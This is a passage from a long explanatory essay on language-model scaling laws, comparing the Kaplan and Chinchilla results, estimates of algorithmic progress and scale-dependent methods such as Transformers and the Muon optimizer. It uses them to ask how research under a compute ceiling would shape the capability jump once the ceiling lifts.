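In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.73. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times larger but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Over the next two years, developers built models with up to 530 billion parameters but still trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

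In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the slope in three ways, getting 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. This implied that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. DeepMind already had Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. To test the result at full scale, the team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the subjects. Because it was a quarter of the size, it also took less compute to run.

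Suppose that the two laws agree at 10²⁰ FLOP on a model of 0.91 billion parameters with 20 tokens for each parameter, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues recommend there. At 10²⁴ FLOP, compute has grown by a factor of 10,000. Kaplan's slope makes the model 10,000^0.73, or about 830, times larger, and a slope of 0.5 makes it 100 times larger:

| | Both laws at 10²⁰ FLOP | Kaplan slope at 10²⁴ | Chinchilla slope at 10²⁴ |
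|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.91 billion | 760 billion | 91 billion |
| Training tokens | 18 billion | 220 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 0.29 | 20 |
| Predicted loss | 2.60 | 2.00 | 1.92 |

Kaplan's slope gives a model about eight times too large and about an eighth of the data it should have. The losses in the last row come from the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their runs:

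loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the unpredictability of the text, the middle term is the penalty for having too few parameters, and the last term is the penalty for having too little data. In the oversized model, the size penalty is only 0.04 but the data penalty is 0.27. With the Chinchilla slope, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.15.

### What the mistake cost

The difference in loss is only 0.08, but loss falls so slowly at this scale that a run with 20 tokens per parameter would reach 2.00 with about an eighth of the compute.

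Gundlach and colleagues derive a general formula for this wasted compute, using the constants that Kaplan and colleagues published instead of assuming that the laws agree at 10²⁰ FLOP. If a run's compute is split between parameters and data according to Kaplan's law, switching to the best split gives a compute-equivalent gain of 1.0 at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰, 3.4 at 10²² and 18 at 10²⁴. The last figure is higher than in the example above because the published constants lead to an even larger model, of about 1.2 trillion parameters. The correction is therefore clearly a scale-dependent improvement, one of two that Gundlach and colleagues say explain most of the past progress they could account for.

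Their formula assumes that developers followed Kaplan's law exactly, but they did not. At Gopher's compute, the optimal size under the law is roughly 800 billion parameters, nearly three times Gopher's size. By the Hoffmann formula, DeepMind used about four times the compute needed to reach Gopher's loss. If it had followed Kaplan's law exactly, it would have used about fourteen times the compute needed to reach the resulting loss. The actual inefficiency was probably closer to the factor of four, at least for Gopher.

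### What went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues found a better scaling law than Kaplan's team, but their explanation for the difference was mostly wrong. They suspected the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every model, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down.

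Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. They aimed for a slope of 0.88, which was Kaplan's raw result before an adjustment for batch size (the amount of text per training step) brought it down to 0.73. They used two collections of web text:

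| Correction, added to those above it | Slope, OpenWebText2 | Slope, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| None (Kaplan's method) | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size (constant learning rate) | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The biggest correction is to count parts of the model that Kaplan and colleagues left out. They excluded the parameters that convert tokens into the model's internal numbers, because the trends looked cleaner without them. They also excluded the last layer, which converts those numbers back into a probability for each possible token. Leaving out that layer missed about 10% of the compute of the largest models that Porian and colleagues trained and about 90% of the compute of the smallest.

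Such an undercount raises the slope because it affects both size and compute. Suppose the best model size really grows 10-fold when compute grows 100-fold, a slope of 0.5. If the smallest model's size and compute are both undercounted by a factor of five, size seems to grow 50-fold and compute 500-fold, and the fitted slope is 0.63.

During warmup, at the start of training, the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's team used a warmup of 3,000 steps, about 1.6 billion tokens, for models of every size. Many small models would have done best to stop before the warmup ended or soon after, but they had to train on extra text to get past it. Small models therefore seemed to need a lot of data, and the need for data seemed to grow slowly with compute. With a batch size of about half a million tokens, the best small models also took only a few hundred steps, which was probably too few.

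Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar diagnosis mostly by calculation. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the parameters that Kaplan had left out, restricted it to the sizes Kaplan had studied, and got a slope of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five models with fewer than five million parameters each. Counting every parameter gave a slope of 0.49, and using Kaplan's count gave 0.74.

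### Whether a ceiling would have hidden the mistake

Larger experiments would have reduced all of these errors without anyone understanding them. In a big enough model, the last layer uses a negligible share of the compute, a 3,000-step warmup is short, and tuning matters less. Under a compute ceiling, researchers can't run those larger experiments, so they can reduce the errors only by improving their methods.

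The two 2024 papers show that better methods can be enough. The runs that Porian and colleagues used to fit their final law took 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, and the largest took about 2.6 × 10¹⁹. A separate search for good optimizer settings took another 2.0 × 10²⁰. Chinchilla's compute budget was more than 20,000 times that of their largest fitted run, yet they predicted the best model size for that budget to within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. Pearce and Song's runs were a thousand times smaller still. Even in the Chinchilla paper, one of the three methods, which gave a slope of 0.49, used no run above 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²² FLOP per run would have allowed all of this work.

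This is good evidence for the transfer premise, but both 2024 teams knew the answer they were looking for. Porian and colleagues could tell they had finished when the slope reached 0.5. Researchers under a compute ceiling would have had no such target, and they could not have detected the error from the quality of the fit. In every row of the table, a straight line explained at least 99% of the variation in best model size, including the row where the slope was 0.86.

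Porian and colleagues also fitted the loss, using a curve that levels off at a floor, and found that it extrapolated well only after they tuned the optimizer. A team that checked its loss predictions against slightly larger runs might therefore have noticed that something was wrong. No compute ceiling prevented such checks, yet more than two years passed between the Kaplan and Chinchilla papers, and in that time developers trained several very large models on too little text. The delay seems to have been due more to a lack of careful checking than to a lack of compute.

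The level of the ceiling also matters. At 10²¹ FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues directly compared a model sized by each law, and the one sized by their own law was clearly better. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the two laws recommend models that do about equally well. Researchers limited to runs of that size could still have fitted the right slope, but a direct comparison wouldn't have shown them the benefit of using it.

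### How well small runs predict large ones now

Some details of the Chinchilla law are also unsettled. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues reported for their fitted loss formula. Its new fit raises the slope from 0.46 to 0.51, which changes the recommended model size by a factor of 1.6 over a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw the best model size begin to grow more slowly at their highest compute budgets, and warned that their law might still overestimate the best size for large models.

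Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model of 268 million. Their success depended mainly on how thoroughly they had searched for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations of settings at each model size, no law was visible, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models were more sensitive to these settings than large ones, with only 7.9% of combinations coming close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million.

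Such a search suits a compute ceiling, since one run of a billion-parameter model takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million parameters. But tuning doesn't make predictions far beyond the small runs reliable. When the team fitted laws to separate samples of 128 small runs, the curves agreed near the data and spread apart further out. Far enough out, a prediction depends mostly on the loss at which the curve levels off, which is hard to estimate from small runs because their losses are far above it. *Skaling* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one large collection of runs, where the Chinchilla formula's errors were about three times larger far outside the fitted range than inside it. A new formula that combines features of the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws did better on most of the tests, so part of the error comes from the choice of formula and may be avoidable.

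Lourie's team also tried to settle, using only small runs, whether a Transformer's normalisation layers should come before or after the main computation in each block. The field took nearly three years to agree that before was better. The small runs favoured the same answer, as long as the team assumed that both designs level off at the same loss. When each design could level off at its own loss, the curves crossed, and putting the layers after the computation appeared better at sizes beyond those tested. This is a serious problem for a stockpile of untested ideas, because the same small runs can support opposite choices for a large run.

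But choosing between options is easier than predicting a number. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 data recipes, which are different ways of collecting, mixing and filtering text. They used 14 model sizes, up to one billion parameters, and trained each model on 100 tokens per parameter. That is five times the Chinchilla ratio and typical of current practice, because a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. They measured how often comparing two recipes on a small model correctly identified the better one for the largest size, judged by average accuracy on ten sets of questions. Comparisons using models with 150 million parameters were correct about 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Eight methods based on scaling laws were no more accurate than this ranking for the same compute.

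An 80% success rate would let a developer discard most bad recipes before a large run. Some of the wrong choices were probably between recipes that performed almost equally well, where a mistake would do little harm. But the largest model used only about 44 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter one. After a ceiling lifted, developers might want to rank recipes for runs thousands of times larger than any they had done, and *DataDecide* can't show whether the rankings would hold over so large an increase.

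### Predicting loss and predicting abilities

The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws predict loss, but people who set or lift a compute ceiling care about what a model can do. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, points out that a loss figure means little until someone links it to real abilities. It adds that scaling laws assume fixed algorithms and data quality, and both would change if research continued under a ceiling.

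Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined results on 46 tasks from an earlier study. As loss fell, performance improved along a smooth, predictable curve on only 18 of them (39%). On the others it got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret. The trend also depended on details of the test. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, gave a clean trend in one study and an erratic one in another that offered fewer answer choices.

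The 39% comes from one set of experiments and probably shouldn't be treated as a general rate. Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers measure performance. *DataDecide* found that small models predicted results much better when performance was measured by the probability a model gave to the right answer instead of whether it picked that answer. With this change, five well-known benchmarks, including two for programming, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's compute. Here too, "predictable" means that small models can identify the better of two recipes, which is much easier than forecasting the score.

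There is also some evidence that models with equal loss have similar abilities, whatever their size or architecture, if they trained on the same data. If that holds, researchers under a ceiling can use loss to compare architectures and optimizers without knowing which abilities a lower loss will bring. They can't use it to compare datasets in the same way, because changing the training text changes how loss relates to ability. Loss is therefore least useful as a guide to better data, which is one of the main things a long period of small-scale research would probably produce.

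### Which way the errors would point

If researchers under a ceiling repeated Kaplan's mistake, the first large models built after the ceiling lifted would be too big and trained on too little text. Capability would at first rise by less than the developers' compute allowed. Once someone found the error, a developer with enough text and chips could correct it in its next run. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction is equivalent to an 18-fold increase in compute for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that judged the overhang by the first run would underestimate it.

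Forecasts of loss would probably be too optimistic as well. Porian and colleagues found that a shorter warmup and better tuning each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 in their smallest runs but hardly at all in larger ones. If researchers skip these steps, their small models perform worse than they could, the curve looks too steep, and they expect too much from extra compute. Kaplan's formula for loss also had no floor. Under that formula, loss falls by 37% between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 26% in the Chinchilla example above, though the comparison is rough because the two teams used different text.

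Abilities could instead exceed expectations. If performance on a task stays near chance in every run below the compute ceiling but rises sharply in runs above it, developers can't predict the rise from small runs, even with an accurate forecast of loss. They could therefore be too optimistic about loss and still fail to foresee a dangerous ability.

Raising the limit in steps would make both kinds of error easier to catch. If the slope is off by 0.23, a tenfold increase in compute produces a model 1.7 times too large, and developers can refit the law before the next step. A single 10,000-fold increase produces a model more than eight times too large.

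## An idea whose advantage grows with compute: from LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023 to two scale-dependent changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's law. The switch to Transformers has mattered far more. If they are right, this leaves much less of the progress to the many small improvements that researchers can find and check in small runs, the kind people usually imagine accumulating under a compute ceiling.

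A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of fixed size. At each token, learned filters called gates control how much of the memory to erase, how much to add and how much to use for the next prediction. Anything the network retains from the first sentence of a page has to last through hundreds of these updates. A Transformer replaces this memory with attention layers, which compare each token directly with the ones before it and take more information from the relevant ones. In training, a Transformer can also process every token of a passage at once, which suits chips built for parallel work, while an LSTM must finish one token before it starts the next. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, after experiments that were tiny by today's standards, and it soon replaced the LSTM in large language models.

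### The trend of three times a year

Forecasts of algorithmic progress often assume that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold each year. Much of the support for that rate comes from one paper. *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted test results for 231 language models to a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and data each become more effective by a fixed percentage every year. In this fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend compounds to a factor of about 22,000.

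The gain of 22,000 is an extrapolation that the researchers call naive, and they say no comparison in their data shows a gain even half that size. They also warn that recent innovations might do little or nothing in much smaller models. Their formula assumes the same yearly gain at every scale, but they couldn't really test this with their data because new methods and bigger budgets arrived together. Versions of the formula in which the scaling exponents changed over time fitted the data nearly as well.

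Later estimates haven't narrowed the range much. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds a central rate of about sixfold a year from benchmark scores, but the estimate ranges from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models sets the baseline. The study lacked the data to test for scale dependence. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay, puts the rate at about tenfold a year once training after the pretraining stage is included, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. It also finds such rates hard to reconcile with actual models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold a year implies a millionfold gain in efficiency between them, yet their algorithms don't look that different.

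### What the small improvements add up to

Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They took a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to get to a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Newer component | Older component | Compute-equivalent gain |
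|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's main computation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer | SGD, a simpler optimizer | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simplified normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Under 1.05 |

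The team also found that papers introducing a method generally reported much larger gains than later papers or the team's own tests did. An initial estimate of the combined gains from untested ideas would therefore be too high if it relied on their inventors' figures.

Multiplying the gains makes the overestimate worse. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. The product of the separate gains implied that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but the fitted scaling curves gave only 1.33. For the modern Transformer over an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain 7.9. The step from the LSTM to the retro Transformer accounts for a factor of about 6 in both cases (21.7/3.55 and 7.9/1.33), so nearly all the excess comes from the four later improvements.

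Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with a Model T engine in an otherwise modern car, where it would perform worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. Removing one component from a finished design can likewise hurt performance more than adding that component originally helped. Part of the shortfall depends on the method of comparison, though. Using individual training curves instead of the fitted ones gives a combined figure of 2.7 for the four improvements, which isn't so far below 3.55.

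Developers under a compute ceiling could handle this problem fairly easily by putting all their new ideas into one small model and measuring their combined effect. They still wouldn't know whether the ideas work together equally well in a large model.

For mixture-of-experts models, which are hard to test at this size, the team used published comparisons and assumed a twofold gain. It left tokenizers (the tools that split text into tokens) out of the total because the estimates were too uncertain. Multiplying 1.33 by 2 gives a gain of about 2.7 for all the counted changes except the two that depend on scale.

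### How the Transformer's advantage grows

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the Transformers. It tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute. Above the floor of 1.9, the losses were:

- modern Transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
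- retro Transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)
- LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

On logarithmic scales the two Transformer lines are almost parallel, so the improvements since 2017 are close to scale-invariant. The LSTM's line is flatter. If the modern Transformer's gain is the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own compute C at equal loss, the gain grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39. Each tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the gain by about 2.4. For the retro Transformer the exponent is 0.33, so each tenfold increase roughly doubles the gain.

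| Transformer's compute | Version of the Transformer | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ FLOP (loss of 5.3) | Modern | 7.9 |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP (loss of 4.4) | Modern | 29 |
| About 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP (2017 budget) | Retro | 77 |
| About 10²² FLOP (2023 budget) | Retro, sized by Kaplan's law | 352 |

Only the first row is entirely within the range of the experiments. An LSTM would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP to match the second row, roughly ten times what the largest LSTM run used. The last two rows are extrapolations. The budgets come from a trend line for notable models, and the largest runs of those years used far more compute.

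The figure of 352 would be several times higher if the Transformer had the right balance of size and data. Gundlach and colleagues count that correction separately, and their total implies a factor of about 3.6 for it at this budget. Multiplying 352 by 3.6, and by 2.7 for everything else, gives roughly their reconstructed total of 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the Transformer alone makes up about 72%.

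A factor of about 6.5 still separates 3,360 from 22,000. Better data and tokenizers, and many small inventions that the team didn't test, could explain some of this gap. The 22,000 figure may also be wrong.

The two studies disagree more sharply about the Transformer itself. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates its gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7, or about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. A February 2026 essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, offers a possible explanation. If the field had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only made them bigger, their lead over LSTMs would have kept growing, and a formula that ties progress to the calendar would have counted that growth as new inventions. Compute rose about 4.2-fold a year along the trend line that Gundlach and colleagues use. By their exponents, the modern Transformer's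 measured gain over an LSTM would have risen by about 75% a year without any new ideas.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total depends on extending curves from about 10¹⁷ FLOP to 10²², a 100,000-fold increase. Epoch AI objects to this extrapolation, noting that the scale dependence might itself change with scale. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the losses at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860. The paper's revision is another reason for caution, since the first version gave totals of 6,930 for 2023 and 21,400 for 2025, and the current version halves the 2023 figure.

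The curves fit the measured points closely, so tuning is a bigger worry than statistical noise. The team's Transformer exponent of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found in larger runs. Researchers have had years to learn how to scale Transformers, but hardly anyone has put the same effort into LSTMs, so there is very little published work to check the LSTM curve against. Turning off dropout (a standard method for preventing overfitting) lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9, and other settings might matter as much. The team also used a standard LSTM and left out variants developed after 2018.

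Other choices probably favoured the LSTM. The models processed only 128 tokens at a time, and Transformers tend to do better relative to LSTMs on longer passages. FLOP counts also exclude the time chips spend idle while an LSTM processes a passage token by token.

The team assumed that both architectures would level off at the same loss. Separate fits put the floor near 1.9 for each, but the runs ended at losses of about 4 or more. A small difference between the floors could substantially change the comparison at 10²² FLOP without showing up in runs that short.

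Some outside evidence supports the middle of the range. An older comparison on English–French translation found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model with 61 times less compute, which is close to the 77 that Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate for 2017. A 2021 study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. It seems safe to conclude that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute over a wide range, but the estimate of its size at 10²² FLOP could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

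### Slower progress at a fixed budget

If much of the measured progress came from growing compute, it would have been slower without that growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an essay from August 2026, uses the first version of the paper to estimate that efficiency would have grown 155-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, instead of 21,400-fold. It would have doubled every 13 months instead of every seven.

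Even the slower rate comes mostly from one invention, the original Transformer. By the current fits, the gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP up to 2023 is a factor of about 170, and the Transformer accounts for a factor of roughly 60. The remaining factor of 2.7, spread over the six years after 2017, is about 18% a year. If a compute ceiling began just after an invention like the Transformer, the stock of further ideas that built up under it might be disappointing for a long time.

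Some proposals for a compute ceiling would also ban research on algorithms, on the assumption that a threefold yearly gain would soon make any fixed ceiling too high. Forethought concludes that if progress at a fixed budget is slower than that, a ceiling lasts longer without a ban, and there is less need for a measure that even its supporters call controversial. The same reasoning weakens the overhang argument, because fewer useful ideas would accumulate each year the ceiling was in place.

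But Gundlach and colleagues didn't test better data, which may be the largest source of progress in small runs. Most of the 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured over six years came from data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers a similar case, the training program nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73. The essay's guess is that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from using the chips more efficiently and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year.

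Cunningham and colleagues give a higher rate, 2.5-fold a year, but they define it by training time, so faster chips may explain part of the rate.

Larger fixed budgets seem to allow faster progress. Epoch AI notes that gpt-oss-20b, a recent open model from OpenAI, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, though both used about the same training compute. That implies a gain of two to five times a year. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities rose in 2025 though training compute grew little, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

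Some progress of this sort depends on distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Under a compute ceiling, developers could still distill existing large models, but they would not get better teachers each year. Recent progress in small models may therefore overstate what small-scale research could do by itself.

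After five years, the stock would be about 14-fold if it grew 1.7-fold a year and 243-fold if it grew threefold a year. The lower figure seems closer to what research confined to small runs would produce, although automated researchers could raise it.

### Ideas that become more valuable while they wait

Scale dependence also strengthens the overhang argument, because more compute alone can make an existing idea more valuable. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm that brings a threefold gain if someone finds it today but might bring a 100-fold gain if no one finds it until training runs are much larger.

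In the fits by Gundlach and colleagues, the methods developed since the LSTM together multiply effective compute by about 170 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 3,360 at 10²² FLOP. If a ceiling had held runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP while developers adopted all these methods, and had then risen to 10²² FLOP, compute would have grown 10,000-fold and the methods' multiplier about 20-fold. Effective compute would therefore have grown about 200,000-fold, compared with 10,000-fold if the methods had been scale-invariant.

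Researchers could recognise some of these ideas before a compute ceiling lifted, but not others. The curves for the modern Transformer and the LSTM cross at about 10¹³ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in a small fraction of a second, so no plausible ceiling would have hidden the Transformer's advantage. But a ceiling of around 10¹⁹ FLOP would have hidden the benefit of the Chinchilla correction, as the comparison of the two laws showed.

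Small runs can also show that an advantage is growing. Gundlach and colleagues carried out their final experiments in three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. They knew which two architectures to compare, and researchers with hundreds of candidates would have a harder job. But a team under a compute ceiling could run the same kind of test on its most promising ideas and save the ones that improve fastest with compute for larger runs. It would have little idea how large the gains would be. A government trying to estimate the overhang would face the same uncertainty, which for the Transformer spans a factor of about 70.

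Forethought points out that a new method has to beat a carefully tuned version of the old one, so poor tuning can hide a small gain. With more compute, the gain from a scale-dependent method grows until it is obvious. Even an awful implementation of the Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today, perhaps by a factor of 100 instead of the 1,000 a good implementation would achieve.

Forethought uses this point against plans that would let compute grow while holding back algorithms, such as the scenario *AI 2040*. The point also matters when a ceiling lifts, because ideas that researchers missed under the ceiling would become easier to find as soon as larger runs began. Rapid progress could therefore continue after developers had used up the ideas they had stored. Finding new ideas would take longer than applying finished ones, and governments that raised the limit in stages would have some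 chance to see it happening.

The share of scale-dependent ideas may be higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues assigned mixture-of-experts a constant gain of 2, but Forethought cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute. The studies differ on its size, with one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at only 10²⁰. Gundlach and colleagues now acknowledge that newer ways of scaling the number of experts might be scale-dependent.

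Reinforcement learning may be a more important case. A model can learn from successful attempts only if it sometimes succeeds, and a small model may fail at a hard task every time. Forethought thinks it rather likely that reinforcement learning methods depend strongly on scale, but nobody has measured how their compute-equivalent gain changes with compute.

### Research that adapts to its budget

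The history of the Transformer may be a poor guide to research under a ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large runs, but suggest this may have been because compute was growing. If research under a lasting ceiling focused on small runs instead, progress at a fixed budget could be faster than history suggests, but the results might help less in a large run.

To see how much this matters, suppose that a ceiling holds runs at 10²² FLOP, that the ideas found under it have a compute-equivalent gain of 10 at that size, and that developers later train with 10²⁵ FLOP. Assume that the gain grows as the cube root of compute for ideas like the Transformer, close to the exponent of 0.33 above, and shrinks at the same rate for ideas suited to small runs.

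| Type of idea | Gain at 10²⁵ FLOP | Jump if developers used the ideas under the ceiling | Jump if the rules barred them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suited to large runs | 100 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Scale-invariant | 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Suited to small runs | 1 | 100 | 1,000 |

Extra compute contributes a factor of 1,000 in every case. If the rules barred developers from using ideas suited to small runs, those ideas add nothing when the ceiling lifts, because at 10²⁵ FLOP they are no better than the old methods. If developers did use them under the ceiling, the jump is only a tenth of the increase in compute. Discovering such ideas faster doesn't help much either. If researchers who specialised in small runs built up a gain of 50 instead of 10, it would shrink to 5 at 10²⁵ FLOP, half the gain from the smaller scale-invariant stock.

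The rate of shrinkage is an assumption, and the historical evidence suggests that research doesn't adapt so completely to its budget. The Transformer's inventors didn't need the prospect of enormous runs to find it. Most of the later improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested were nearly scale-invariant, even though developers adopted them while compute was growing quickly. So a few years without growth might not tilt new ideas much towards small runs either. The middle row is probably the best starting point for ordinary changes to architecture and training, though an occasional idea in the top row could be worth more than all the others together.

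Expectations about the ceiling would also affect the mix. A developer that expects it to lift in three years has a commercial reason to prepare methods for large runs and to use small runs to test whether the methods' advantage grows with compute. Researchers who believe the ceiling is permanent have no such reason, so if it lifted unexpectedly, more of their work would fall in the bottom row.

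## Ideas that shrink or need changes at scale: Muon, other optimizers and data filtering

Many published improvements stop working when another team tries them. The best-known demonstration is *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021). They implemented many of the changes to the Transformer proposed since 2017 in one shared codebase at Google and tested each on common language tasks. Most brought no meaningful improvement. Those that helped were mostly minor, such as a different activation function, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase. The team suspected that many published gains depended on details of the original code.

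This is evidence that ideas often fail to transfer between research groups, but only indirect evidence that they fail to scale. The test also predicted later adoption fairly well. SwiGLU, RMSNorm and mixture-of-experts were among the changes that helped, and large models now commonly use all three.

Optimizers are a more direct test of whether small-scale results hold at larger scale. Muon went from training a model with 124 million parameters to training one with a trillion in less than a year. It needed changes along the way, and researchers still disagree about how much of its advantage remains in large runs.

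### What an optimizer does

At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into new parameter values.

AdamW, the standard choice for years, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (m) and one of the gradient's square (v). It then sets

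new value = old value − η × (m/√v + λ × old value)

where η is the learning rate. Dividing by √v makes parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. The term with λ, called weight decay, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero.

AdamW treats each parameter separately, although most of a Transformer's parameters belong to matrices. Muon, which Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) described in *Muon: An optimizer for hidden layers in neural networks*, updates each matrix as a whole:

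1. Multiply the running total of past gradients by 0.95 and add the new gradient.
2. Divide the total by its overall size.
3. Apply a fixed formula five times to even out the total's directions.
4. Multiply the result by the learning rate and subtract it from the matrix.

The unusual third step makes the strengths of an update's directions more equal. Any matrix is a sum of independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. In a typical gradient, a few directions are far stronger than the rest. If the strengths are 0.99, 0.1 and 0.01, an ordinary update goes almost entirely in the strongest direction. Muon replaces each strength x with 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵. After five rounds, all three strengths are between about 0.7 and 1.2, so the model learns in all three directions at similar speeds. Developers still use AdamW for parameters that don't suit this method, such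 as those in the model's first and last layers.

### From a speed contest to a trillion parameters

Muon's early successes came in public speed contests in late 2024. Training with Muon matched the smallest GPT-2 model 1.35 times as fast as the previous record, and cut the record for an image-recognition task from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one chip.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then tried Muon on larger models. In February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage shrank as they increased the model size and the amount of training text. They traced this to two faults.

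The original Muon had no weight decay. The team trained a model of about 800 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, roughly five times the usual amount for its size. The original Muon reduced the loss quickly at first, but some weights grew too large over time. In larger runs, weights and layer outputs grew too large for the 16-bit number format used in training to represent precisely. With weight decay, Muon finished with a lower loss than both AdamW and the original version.

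Muon's updates were also smaller in larger matrices. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical change to an entry, before multiplying by the learning rate, was 1/√max(A, B), or about 1/32 when the longer side is 1,024 and 1/91 when it is 8,192. In a single small model, tuning the learning rate largely compensates for this because most matrices have similar dimensions. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), which makes the typical change 0.2 at any matrix size, close to AdamW's. They could then reuse the learning rate and weight decay they had tuned for AdamW.

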